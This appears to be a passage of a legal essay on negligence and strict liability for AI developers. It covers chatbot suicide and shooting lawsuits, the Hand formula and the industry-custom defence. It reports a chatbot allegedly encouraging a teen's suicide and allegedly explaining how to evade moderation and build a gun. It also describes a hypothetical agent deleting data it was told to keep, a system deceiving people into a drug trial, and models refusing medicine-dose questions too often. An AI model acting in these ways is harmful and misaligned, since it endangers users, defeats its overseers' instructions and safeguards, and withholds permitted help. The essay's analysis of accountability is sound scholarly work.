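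The defendants argued that they owed the boy no duty because they had no special relationship with him. Florida law doesn't ordinarily require anyone to prevent another person's suicide unless they have taken custody of that person. Garcia conceded that the defendants had no physical custody, and the judge noted that she had cited no authority for treating their control over the app as a substitute. But the judge found a duty under *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), which holds that a person whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others owes them a duty. A later Florida decision adds that the person must be in a position to control the risk. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew of the app's dangers, and they had released it to the public anyway. The judge also let a separate failure-to-warn claim proceed because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if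 she had known the risks.

The judge had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true, and her decision doesn't bind other courts. No jury has weighed the evidence. JURIST reports that in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the suit for good cause.

The suits over the Florida State University shooting raise the harder problem of a user who attacks others. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first argument may be weaker against a finding of duty here than it would be elsewhere, because *McCain* requires only a general risk, but it could still help OpenAI on breach and causation. OpenAI also invokes free speech. A victim's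 widow has replied that the company can't hide behind the First Amendment (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The judge in *Garcia* declined, at an early stage of that case, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. OpenAI's motion was still pending in October 2026.

The Tumbler Ridge suits involve a person who had repeatedly described gun violence to ChatGPT and whose account OpenAI flagged and banned in June 2025. Staff discussed calling the police, but the company decided against it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report retold by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). In February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including at a school.

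By early September the litigation had grown to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled a recommendation to alert the police, which the company denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia has also sued.

OpenAI replies that it has no duty like a psychotherapist's to warn of a serious threat against a readily identifiable person. It also says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026)). If California law applies and the shooter never named a target, *Thompson* is a good defense against the claim that OpenAI should have warned someone, but a much weaker one against the claim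 that ChatGPT helped the shooter. IT之家 mentions a report by *Mother Jones* that ChatGPT told the shooter how to evade OpenAI's moderation and make a 3D-printed gun. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively.

An American court may never decide either point, because OpenAI also argues that the cases belong in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). In early December the judge ordered the release of most of the shooter's conversations, but that ruling was about secrecy and did not decide the question of duty.

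California's state courts are handling another group of suits together in San Francisco as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Tech Justice Law expects its October suits to join them. Families have made similar allegations in other suits, including *Raine v. OpenAI*, which concerns a teenager's suicide. No court appears to have ruled on duty in the coordinated cases yet.

A California appeals court recently refused to revive negligence claims by four school districts against Meta, TikTok and other companies over children's mental health (Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*). The decision may limit claims from parties further removed from the injury, and British Columbia could face a similar obstacle if it seeks to recover its own costs.

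### A wider duty for agents that behave like criminals

Ramakrishnan wants courts to fill some of the gaps for financial and emotional harm. Under his proposal, developers would have to take reasonable care not to create or release AI agents that commit acts that would be crimes or intentional torts if a comparable human did them. The victim would still have to prove that the developer was careless. The defrauded buyer would have a claim, and so would an innocent shopper whom a store's AI security agent locked in as a suspected thief.

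He rejects broader rules. A general duty to avoid causing severe distress might let users sue when a company retires a model they had grown attached to, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A general duty not to enable fraud could apply to a programming teacher whose pupil later became a scammer. He argues that developers of agents are different because they made the agent that commits the fraud, and many have promised governments to guard against such behaviour.

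One relevant precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee responsible, although the loss was purely financial. The majority stressed that the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that he was a special risk. For an AI agent, test results could serve the same role as the employee's past behaviour. A finding that a model deceives people would then help establish both the duty to supervise it and the breach of that duty.

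One objection is that this would expose developers to unlimited claims. Judge Cardozo warned in *Ultramares* of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class", and an agent with millions of users could defraud many people before anyone noticed. Some critics think the existing suits are dangerous enough. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a commentary on the *Garcia* ruling, Goldman writes that plaintiffs' lawyers may destroy the AI industry, but also that early wins may give plaintiffs false hope.

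Ramakrishnan's answer is to keep the limits of whichever tort a court borrows from. For fraud, the victim must have reasonably relied on the lie. This requirement restricts the kinds of claim more than their number, but it meets much of Cardozo's concern. The businesses near the gas leak lost money because other people had moved away, whereas a fraud victim loses money directly to the agent. The total losses might be very large, but they wouldn't spread indefinitely.

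The objection is stronger against the extensions he considers next. One would cover a customer-service agent that makes an offer by mistake. Another would cover an agent that repeatedly enters someone's database and damages nothing, but leaves the owner to pay for an investigation. These cases are closer to ordinary malfunctions, and a duty that covered them would be hard to distinguish from the general duty he rejects.

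The deletions could fall on either side of his line. A person who deletes a client's files by accident commits no intentional tort, but one who understands an instruction to keep them and deletes them anyway may well commit one. If courts adopted the wider duty, the developer's liability could depend on whether the three logs show that the agent had registered the instruction before it deleted the data.

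## How much care is enough

Under California's standard jury instruction on negligence, which Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors consider how "a reasonably careful person" would have acted in the company's situation. That doesn't help a compliance officer much in deciding in advance whether a safeguard is worth its cost. Lawyers and economists have a more exact test, from a case about a sunken barge.

### The Hand formula

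In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor after a tug's crew readjusted the ropes holding a row of barges. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and it sank with its cargo of US government flour. The barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. If he had been on board, he could have reported the leak in time for nearby tugs to pump out the water.

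In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a federal appeals court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

Hand applied the formula without numbers. He reasoned that it was fair to expect an attendant on board during the working day, because the wartime harbour was crowded and tugs were constantly moving barges. The owner therefore had to bear part of the loss.

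Few precautions remove a risk completely, so economists use a marginal version of the formula. It compares the extra cost of one more precaution with the extra loss that precaution would prevent:

extra cost < (expected loss without the precaution) − (expected loss with it)

A careful company keeps adding precautions until the next one would cost more than it saves. Courts rarely do this calculation. The Restatement (Third) treats likelihood, severity and burden as the main factors in deciding whether someone was careless, and juries weigh them loosely. But the calculation is a good way for a company to check its decision before anyone sues.

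### Pricing a precaution for the deletions

Suppose customers will give the agent model a million tasks a month, and each wrongful deletion costs a customer $500 on average. The engineers propose making the agent ask for confirmation before it deletes anything. This would cost $400,000 a month, including the time customers spend answering, and would stop 80% of the wrongful deletions.

At the measured failure rate of 0.6%, the agent would wrongly delete data 6,000 times a month, at a cost of $3 million. The confirmation step would prevent $2.4 million of that, six times what it costs. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of the 95% interval. Its last column covers a second precaution, in which another model reviews each deletion and catches half of the wrongful ones that the confirmation step misses.

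| True failure rate | Deletions a month with no precaution | Loss they cause | Loss the confirmation step prevents | Further loss the reviewing model prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 1,200 | $0.6 million | $0.48 million | $0.06 million |
| 0.6% | 6,000 | $3.0 million | $2.4 million | $0.3 million |
| 1.74% | 17,400 | $8.7 million | $7.0 million | $0.87 million |

The confirmation step is worth its cost even if the true deletion rate is at the bottom of the interval, and would stop being worthwhile only if the rate were below 0.1%. The company therefore can't justify leaving the step out by arguing that three deletions in 500 runs give an uncertain estimate.

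Suppose the reviewing model would cost $600,000 a month. If the confirmation step is already in place, reasonable care doesn't require adding the model, because at the measured rate it would prevent only $0.3 million of losses a month, compared with $1.5 million on its own. That changes if the true rate is above 1.2%. The test results don't rule this out, so it would make sense to pay for more testing. About 3,000 runs would normally be enough to tell a rate of 0.6% from one of 1.2%.

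The other inputs may be less certain than the failure rate. Customers who see the same question 50 times a day will start clicking "yes" without reading it. At the measured failure rate, the confirmation step would still pay for itself if it stopped only 14% of deletions, but at the low end of the range it would have to stop two-thirds.

The company could also dispute the $500 figure by arguing that lost business data shouldn't count at all, since negligence law often doesn't compensate purely financial loss. But if one deletion in 10,000 contributed to an injury that a court would value at $5 million, those injuries alone would average $500 per deletion, and the calculation would come out the same.

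### When the harm is larger than the company

A company can't pay out more than it owns, and some of the harms that safety frameworks cover would bankrupt almost any company. In a hypothetical example from Ramakrishnan, a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2% risk of causing a $200 billion catastrophe. It can choose a basic, advanced or comprehensive safety regime. The last column below adds the cost of each regime to the developer's expected loss under strict liability, given that it can lose at most $5 billion.

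| Safety regime | Cost | Risk of catastrophe | Expected harm to everyone | Total expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

All three regimes pass the Hand test. Going from advanced to comprehensive, for example, costs an extra $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm. But under strict liability, a developer that cares only about money stops at the basic regime, because the advanced one would cost it $40 million more and save it only $25 million in expected liability.

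Negligence can do better, because a developer that takes reasonable care doesn't have to pay damages. If courts treat the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer can adopt it for $50 million and avoid liability, which is cheaper than the $60 million total for the basic regime. But the Hand formula sets the standard at the comprehensive regime, which costs $200 million. If courts insisted on that, the developer would do better on these figures to stay with the basic regime and risk its assets, so the stricter standard would produce less care than the more lenient one.

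Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence liability gives the developer "a significant rational incentive" to adopt both the advanced and the comprehensive regimes, depending on how closely courts track the reductions in risk, but the numbers support this only for the advanced regime. Even with no precautions, the developer's expected liability is $100 million, so the threat of a lawsuit can't by itself justify spending $200 million on the comprehensive regime.

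The result also depends on how much the developer has to lose. Under negligence, a developer with more than about $30 billion at stake would choose the comprehensive regime, provided that courts required it. Under strict liability, the threshold is about $37.5 billion. Google has far more than that, so both rules would lead it to the same choice in this example. The advantage of negligence is greatest when a company is small relative to the damage it could do.

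Real companies have other reasons to be careful. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the reputational damage from a lawsuit can deter a company more than the financial loss. He also argues that under negligence, a general counsel can tell the chief executive that better testing might save the company from bankruptcy, because a jury might find that the company was careful. Under strict liability, the general counsel can't make that argument, and Ramakrishnan expects more of the decisions to fall to businesspeople and programmers, who may be less sensitive to the risks.

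Either kind of liability could also make things worse after a disaster. A developer that expects a ruinous judgment in three years has little left to lose and might rush out a risky model, hoping to earn enough to survive.

Weil would deal with bankruptcy by awarding punitive damages for near misses. He imagines an AI system that manipulates people into joining a drug trial in which some of them suffer terrible side effects. The harm is small enough to compensate, but it shows that the system will deceive people in ways its makers didn't intend, and a more cunning system might have waited for a bigger opportunity. The court would therefore make the company pay for the catastrophe it risked as well as the harm it caused. Weil also explains the idea in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024).

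Punitive damages for near misses can cover uninsurable harm only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but with ten they could cover only ten times that amount. In Ramakrishnan's example, the harm is 40 times the developer's assets, so there would have to be about 40 near misses per catastrophe, each leading to damages roughly equal to those assets.

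American courts would struggle to award such sums. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said punitive damages ten or more times the compensatory award will rarely be constitutional. A near miss that did $1 million of harm would normally support less than $10 million in punitive damages, far below the billions that Weil's proposal requires.

### Can negligence reach the decision to release?

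Bankruptcy is one part of a larger dispute over whether developers should pay for harm even when they were careful. With the confirmation step in place, the agent would still wrongly delete data about 1,200 times a month. Customers bear the resulting $600,000 loss under negligence, whereas under strict liability the developer pays it and must decide whether the agent is still worth selling.

Weil thinks the developer should have to ask that question about any frontier model, but that negligence law won't require it. If he runs someone over in his SUV, he writes, a court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Similarly, a developer that has done all the standard tests probably won't have to defend its decision to release a model that nobody fully understands. In a July 2026 manuscript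 that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil adds that some failures come from behaviour that science can't yet predict or prevent, so a court couldn't name a precaution the developer should have taken.

Ramakrishnan replies that not releasing the model is a precaution. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about a diet drug, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also quotes Lord Reid in the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), where a cricket ball hit a woman in the street outside a ground. Lord Reid said that if a club can't play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, it shouldn't play there at all.

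Social norms allow people to take a longer drive for the scenery, but Ramakrishnan sees no similar norm for releasing a dangerous AI system. He found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour, and he thinks one that did would invite punitive damages.

Ramakrishnan has the stronger legal argument, but it may not help plaintiffs very often. The cricket club won *Bolton v. Stone* because players had seldom hit a ball out of the ground and the chance of hitting anyone was tiny. Ramakrishnan also accepts that judges sometimes refuse to let a jury decide whether making a product was careless in itself. When the precaution is not releasing the model, the burden in the Hand formula includes everything users would have gained from it. If the agent saves its customers $10 million a month, nobody will persuade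 a jury that $600,000 of lost data made it unreasonable to sell. The claim would be much more plausible against a model that could help someone build a biological weapon and gives most users little they can't get elsewhere.

Those gains to users are also Ramakrishnan's main reason for opposing strict liability. A developer captures only part of the good its model does, so making it pay for all the harm could stop it from offering worthwhile things. He gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses an answer to hurt themselves, it will make the model refuse far too often. Weil would rather reward the benefits through subsidies. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change the decision about doses, because each refusal would still save the company money.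 To change that decision, a subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, and no legislature is likely to write one.

Strict liability could instead cover only abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, and leave questions about medicine to negligence. Under the Restatement (Third), an activity in common use can't count as abnormally dangerous. Weil argues in his paper that training frontier models is clearly not in common use, given the computing power it takes. If he is right, the remaining question is whether a highly significant risk remains even when the developer takes reasonable care.

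Ramakrishnan thinks this argument will get weaker as more companies build such models. Courts have also generally refused to apply the doctrine to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than use them. He also doubts that anyone can draw the line between dangerous models and others. A model that carries out a whole cyberattack by itself is surely dangerous, but one that finds flaws in complicated code is harder to place, because defenders need that ability too. This objection seems less serious than the others, since safety frameworks already draw such lines, though rather roughly.

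### Proving carelessness when the evidence is inside the company

In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to prove breach, usually with the developer's own records and an expert who can explain them. Ramakrishnan points out such experts may be hard to find. Many of the people who know how frontier developers test their models used to work for one, and may still own shares in it. Independent evaluators rely on developers for access to models, which gives the evaluators a reason not to testify against them.

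He calls his solution a behavioural malfunction doctrine. If the plaintiff shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the jury could find the developer careless without any other evidence of breach. Courts already allow something similar under *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") when an accident is of a kind that normally results from carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had been careful.

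Ramakrishnan suggests several ways to define a malfunction. The model might do something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, violate a clear expectation of safety, or go against the developer's own specific intentions. An agent that deletes data after someone told it to keep the data would probably meet either of the last two definitions.

But it doesn't follow that the company was careless. Suppose half of all comparable developers use the confirmation step, and their agents otherwise fail at the measured rate. For every 1,200 deletions by agents with the step, there would be 6,000 by agents without it. A random deletion would then have an 83% chance of coming from a developer that left out a precaution it should have taken. If 95% of developers used the step, that chance would be only 21%, and most deletions would come from careful developers.

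Ramakrishnan has more extreme behaviour in mind, such as a chatbot urging a user to commit suicide. He argues that a failure that bad strongly suggests that the developer either missed a serious risk or knew about it and released the model anyway. This is more convincing, but when a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, even extraordinarily rare failures will sometimes happen. The milder version of the doctrine allows for this better, because the jury would still hear the developer's evidence and could decide that the developer had been careful.

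Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. The producer can rebut the presumption, but showing that it took reasonable care isn't enough, because liability under the directive doesn't depend on fault.

### Proving that the carelessness made the difference

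A plaintiff who proves that the developer was careless must also show that this carelessness, and not just the model, caused the harm. If the developer skipped a test, that includes showing that it would have acted on the result. Weil expects plaintiffs to find causation very hard to prove, because nobody can trace an AI model's behaviour step by step through its inner workings. He sees this difficulty as another reason for strict liability.

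Ramakrishnan replies that courts often require less proof of causation when the defendant's carelessness is the reason nobody can be sure what caused the harm. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required. Nobody had seen what happened, so California's Supreme Court made the motel prove that its failings had not caused the deaths.

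In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital told her to take double the maximum dose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that the overdose was careless because it made harmful side effects more likely, and that when such harm followed, a court could infer that the overdose caused it.

The deletions show why this leniency matters. If the company left out the confirmation step, a customer who lost data could show that the omission probably caused the loss, because the step would have had an 80% chance of preventing it. The reviewing model would catch only half of the remaining deletions, so a customer who blamed the loss on its absence would have a 50% chance of being right, just short of "more likely than not". If the true failure rate were 1.74%, the company would be careless to leave out the reviewing model but might never have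 to pay damages for doing so.

The same problem weakens Ramakrishnan's argument about bankruptcy. Moving from the basic regime to the advanced one halves the risk of catastrophe, from 1% to 0.5%. A developer that stopped at the basic regime could argue that the disaster was as likely as not to have happened anyway. If courts accepted this, the developer would escape liability and have no financial reason to adopt the advanced regime. Negligence law creates the incentive he describes only if judges reason as Calabresi did.

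Under strict liability, the plaintiff would not have to show that more careful conduct would have prevented the harm, but would still have to show that the model caused it. After a cyberattack, the victims would need to prove that the attacker used this particular model and could not have carried out the attack without it. Logs can help prove that the attacker used the model if the developer runs it on its own servers, but there may be none if the attacker downloaded the weights. Ramakrishnan adds that judges tend to be lenient about causation when a defendant has clearly been careless. He suspects that under strict liability they would either keep considering carelessness without admitting it or become stricter about causation.

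### A contested breach: *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), his parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts over several months and helped him plan his death. They accuse OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn, and plead each claim under both strict products liability and negligence.

The dispute over breach is about testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to 13 May 2024 so that it would beat Google's Gemini by a day. The family says this cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week, and that chief executive Sam Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. OpenAI responds, as quoted by Ramakrishnan, that it tested the model thoroughly before release, including "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health",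 and that the model passed.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can run good tests in a week and still leave out the one that mattered. Under the Hand formula, the jury would have to ask what the missing weeks of testing would have cost and revealed. Beating Google by a day might have been worth a lot to OpenAI, but it was worth very little to anyone else, so a jury is unlikely to see a short delay as a heavy burden.

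It is harder to say what the extra time would have revealed. More weeks of short test conversations might never have exposed a fault that develops over months of talking to one person. The family's case would be much stronger if discovery showed that OpenAI had originally planned to test long conversations and dropped those tests to meet the launch date.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems tracked Adam's decline and never stopped it. This may be the better argument, because the precaution would have used information the company already had. Ramakrishnan is wary of making developers liable for everything their models tell people, but thinks they should be answerable if they fail to use readily available monitoring that would have detected strong signs of distress. OpenAI alleges that Adam was already mentally ill, which bears on causation. The family would have to show that an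 intervention would probably have saved him, or persuade the judge to relax the usual standard of proof. Under the malfunction doctrine, they could get the question of breach to a jury by proving what ChatGPT said to him, but they would still need to prove causation.

A jury is unlikely to hear this soon. *Raine* is one of the coordinated San Francisco cases, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In August 2026 the court was still deciding which lawyers would lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

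## Industry practice and the state-of-the-art defence

In *Raine*, OpenAI described its testing as "state-of-the-art", which has at least three legal meanings: what companies in an industry usually do, what engineers could have built at the time, or what anyone could have known about a danger. A developer can meet one of these standards but not another. Suppose no other company makes its agents ask for confirmation before they delete data. If the developer in the invented case also left out this step, it would be following ordinary practice, even though its engineers could easily have added it and its testers already knew why customers might need it.

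### What other companies usually do

Lawyers call the usual practice of an industry its custom. Whether a company followed custom is evidence of whether it took reasonable care, but does not settle the case. The leading authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another shipping case, decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. Learned Hand wrote the opinion fifteen years before he set out his formula.

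In March 1928 the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed a safe anchorage in Delaware in fair weather, and each then lost a barge in a gale. Four other tows had taken shelter that afternoon after a mildly worrying radio forecast, and a worse one followed that evening. The masters of the two tugs heard neither forecast because their radios, which they owned themselves, did not work. Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios.

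Hand accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care. But he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. He also gave a narrower reason, which lawyers quote less often. The tug owners had no custom on radios to rely on, because "some had them, some did not", and the court could at least say that the companies with radios were right and the others too slack. This reason may be more useful against an AI developer, because a plaintiff can look for a competitor that took the precaution instead of having to persuade a judge that a whole industry is careless.

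Custom can also help a plaintiff directly. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), the glass door of a bathtub shattered and badly cut a tenant. An expert testified that builders had commonly used safety glass in such doors since the 1950s. New York's highest court held that this evidence could support a finding that the landlord was careless, though it ordered a new trial for other reasons. The court said a custom doesn't have to be universal, as long as it is "fairly well defined and in the same calling or business".

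Courts usually let the medical profession's own practice define reasonable care, which gives doctors more protection. Courts will probably not defer to AI engineers in the same way, because they have no licence and no professional body to discipline them.

### Whether the safety frameworks amount to a custom

By the end of 2025 twelve companies had published safety frameworks, which looks like the start of an industry custom. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared all twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* for SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, an Emirati company, scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16%,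 Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%.

The totals are less useful to a lawyer than the scores for particular practices, since a plaintiff has to point to a particular precaution.

| Practice | What the twelve frameworks commit to |
|---|---|
| A set procedure for deciding whether to develop or release a model | Ten companies score at least 50% |
| Outside audits or reviews | G42 scores 90%, Anthropic 75% and OpenAI 50% |
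| An executive responsible for AI risk | Anthropic scores 75% and nobody else more than 25% |
| Regular emergency drills | NVIDIA commits to them |
| A search for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet | Nobody scores more than 10% |

These companies probably share a custom of having a framework, testing whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks, and following a set procedure before release. That custom does not yet cover where to set the thresholds or what to do when a model crosses one. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for the most expensive responses, such as pausing development.

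Outside audits and emergency drills look more like the tugs' radios, because only some companies have promised them. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that copied the best commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. A plaintiff's expert could use that figure to argue that better care was practical. The developer could reasonably reply that the scores measure written commitments, which companies don't always keep. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the model card it had promised. The developer could add that the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria came from companies outside the five leading developers. Those companies may find it easy to promise things they will seldom have to do. It could also point out that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

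A developer that wants to rely on custom has a harder problem, because several frameworks tie a company's safeguards to what its competitors do. Google DeepMind's lets it use "marginal risk increases relative to competitors" to justify a release, and the version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI scored let the company lower its safeguards in some circumstances if competitors lacked equivalent ones. If every company does this, the industry's practice can get steadily worse while each company still matches the others. Hand's rule that an industry can't set its own test directly addresses this problem.

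### Technical standards in court

A technical standard states good practice more formally than a custom does. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) reviewed 107 American decisions that discussed industry standards. Complying with a standard was almost never conclusive, and breaking one rarely was either. Judges often spent more effort on whether hearing about the standard would help or mislead the jury.

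A 2025 trial over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot shows how little a standard may help a defendant. The judge allowed Tesla to use an industry classification to argue that its system required a driver's constant supervision, but the jury still ordered the company to pay more than $240 million.

Following a standard can help a defendant more when the plaintiff asks for punitive damages. In *Hernandez v. Crown Equipment* (2015), a judge rejected a claim for punitive damages against a forklift maker whose truck met the relevant standards. But in Pennsylvania, a manufacturer in a strict liability case can't use compliance to show that its design was safe. The state's Supreme Court confirmed this in *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023) because it wanted juries to look at the product and ignore how careful the company had been.

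Hurwitz and Lu drafted much of their survey with ChatGPT, and some of the citations are wrong. One footnote attributes the phrase "collective and cumulative learning" to *The T.J. Hooper*, which doesn't contain it. Their main finding is consistent with the Restatement (Third), but a lawyer should read any case they list before citing it.

Two AI standards are likely to come up often. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US government's standards institute, is voluntary guidance on how to identify, measure and manage risks. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how a company manages its AI work, and independent auditors can certify that a company meets it. Neither sets a limit on how often an agent may delete protected data. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could help the developer show that it had a sensible process for handling safety findings, but it would be much weaker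 evidence that the developer handled the three deletions well.

Judges also consider whom a standard addresses and who wrote it. In *Almonte v. Averna* (2015), an expert could not use workplace safety rules against a machine maker, because nobody had shown that manufacturers followed rules written for employers. A court could reject the use of a standard for hospitals that deploy AI agents against a developer for the same reason. In another case, the court considered evidence that the committee that wrote a supposed consensus standard did not represent a broad range of interests. Plaintiffs could make that argument about the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that writes best practices for frontier AI and whose members include developers.

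### States that give credit for compliance

A legislature can give a standard more weight than judges do. Existing laws in Texas, Utah and Michigan presume, in at least some product liability cases, that a product that met the relevant government standards was not defective or that its maker is not liable. The plaintiff can rebut the presumption, for example in Texas by proving that the federal standard didn't adequately protect the public. These laws are unlikely to help an AI developer much. The Texas law covers mandatory federal safety standards, and NIST's framework is voluntary. Utah's law refers to government standards for the industry, which gives a developer slightly more room to argue that the framework qualifies.

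Michigan once made drug companies immune from most suits over medicines that the Food and Drug Administration had approved. Hurwitz and Lu use this law as their example of making compliance a nearly complete defence. Michigan repealed the immunity in 2023, effective early 2024.

Some newer laws name AI standards. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through red-teaming, or through an internal review if the company substantially follows NIST's guidance or a similar framework. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so this defence applies to the state's penalties and doesn't stop an injured person from suing in negligence. Colorado wrote a similar defence into its 2024 AI Act but postponed the act from February to June 2026, and a compliance officer would need to check the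 current text before relying on it. As first passed, the Colorado defence concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and would not have covered deleted files.

Ohio's data breach law comes closer to what developers would like. Since 2018 it has given companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity standard a defence to tort claims that their poor security caused a breach of personal data. The defence could help a developer if hackers steal its customers' records, but it would not apply if the developer's AI agent deletes them.

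### What was technically possible

In a design defect case, "state of the art" often means that no safer design was feasible when the company sold the product. In *Boatland of Houston v. Bailey* (1980), a man fell out of his fishing boat, which circled back and killed him. His family argued that the boat should have had a switch to stop the engine when the driver fell out. The Texas Supreme Court held that the jury could consider evidence that no such switch was available when the dealer sold the boat. The court distinguished feasibility from industry custom, because a device may be feasible even if nobody in the industry uses it. The dissenting judges thought the majority had confused the two, since the switch was a simple device that someone could have made years earlier.

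AI developers will be able to raise the state-of-the-art defence for many missing safeguards. Nobody can currently guarantee that a model will always follow its instructions, so a plaintiff can't easily claim that the developer should have built one that does. A confirmation step, however, is ordinary software. The developer could not plausibly argue that it was beyond the technology of 2026, though it could dispute whether the step was worth its cost.

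A standard published after an accident can help prove that a safer design was feasible. In *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let the plaintiffs rely on a later standard to show that a safer lift was possible. Similarly, a 2027 standard requiring AI agents to ask before deleting data could help a customer who lost files to an agent in 2026. It would be much less useful for proving that developers knew about the danger in 2026.

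Changes a developer makes after an accident can sometimes be used against it. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a plaintiff can't use a later repair to prove negligence or a defect, because judges don't want to discourage repairs. But the plaintiff can use it to prove that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes this. If a developer tells the jury it couldn't have added a confirmation step, the plaintiff may be able to show that it added one three weeks after the loss. California's state courts give defendants less protection, because they don't apply their version of the rule to strict products liability claims.

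### What anyone could have known

The strongest form of the defence is that nobody could have discovered the danger. New Jersey's Supreme Court changed its approach to this argument within two years.

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), workers and their families sued companies that had sold asbestos without a warning. The companies said that until the 1960s nobody realised how dangerous asbestos was to people who installed insulation or worked near it. The workers disputed this, but the court assumed it was true and still refused to allow the state-of-the-art defence. "Essentially, state-of-the-art is a negligence defense," the court wrote. It explains why the seller wasn't to blame, which is irrelevant in strict liability. The court thought a company that sold an unsafe product should compensate the people it injured, and hoped that liability would also encourage manufacturers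 to do more safety research.

In *Feldman v. Lederle* (1984), a young woman's teeth had turned grey after she took an antibiotic as a small child. The drug company said nobody knew of this side effect when it wrote its warnings. This time the court accepted that a company should only have to warn of dangers it could have known about, and it limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances. But it made the company prove that the knowledge wasn't reasonably available, because the company was better placed to know. Like the court in *Borel*, it held the company to an expert's knowledge. It also required the company to warn of new dangers as it learned of them.

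Most American states are now closer to *Feldman*. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), California's Supreme Court limited strict liability for missing warnings to dangers that were known or knowable under the "generally recognized and prevailing best scientific and medical knowledge" of the time. That standard would help a developer if the only evidence of a danger was an obscure result that few experts accepted. In a negligence claim, the developer would still have to explain what it did about any result it had seen.

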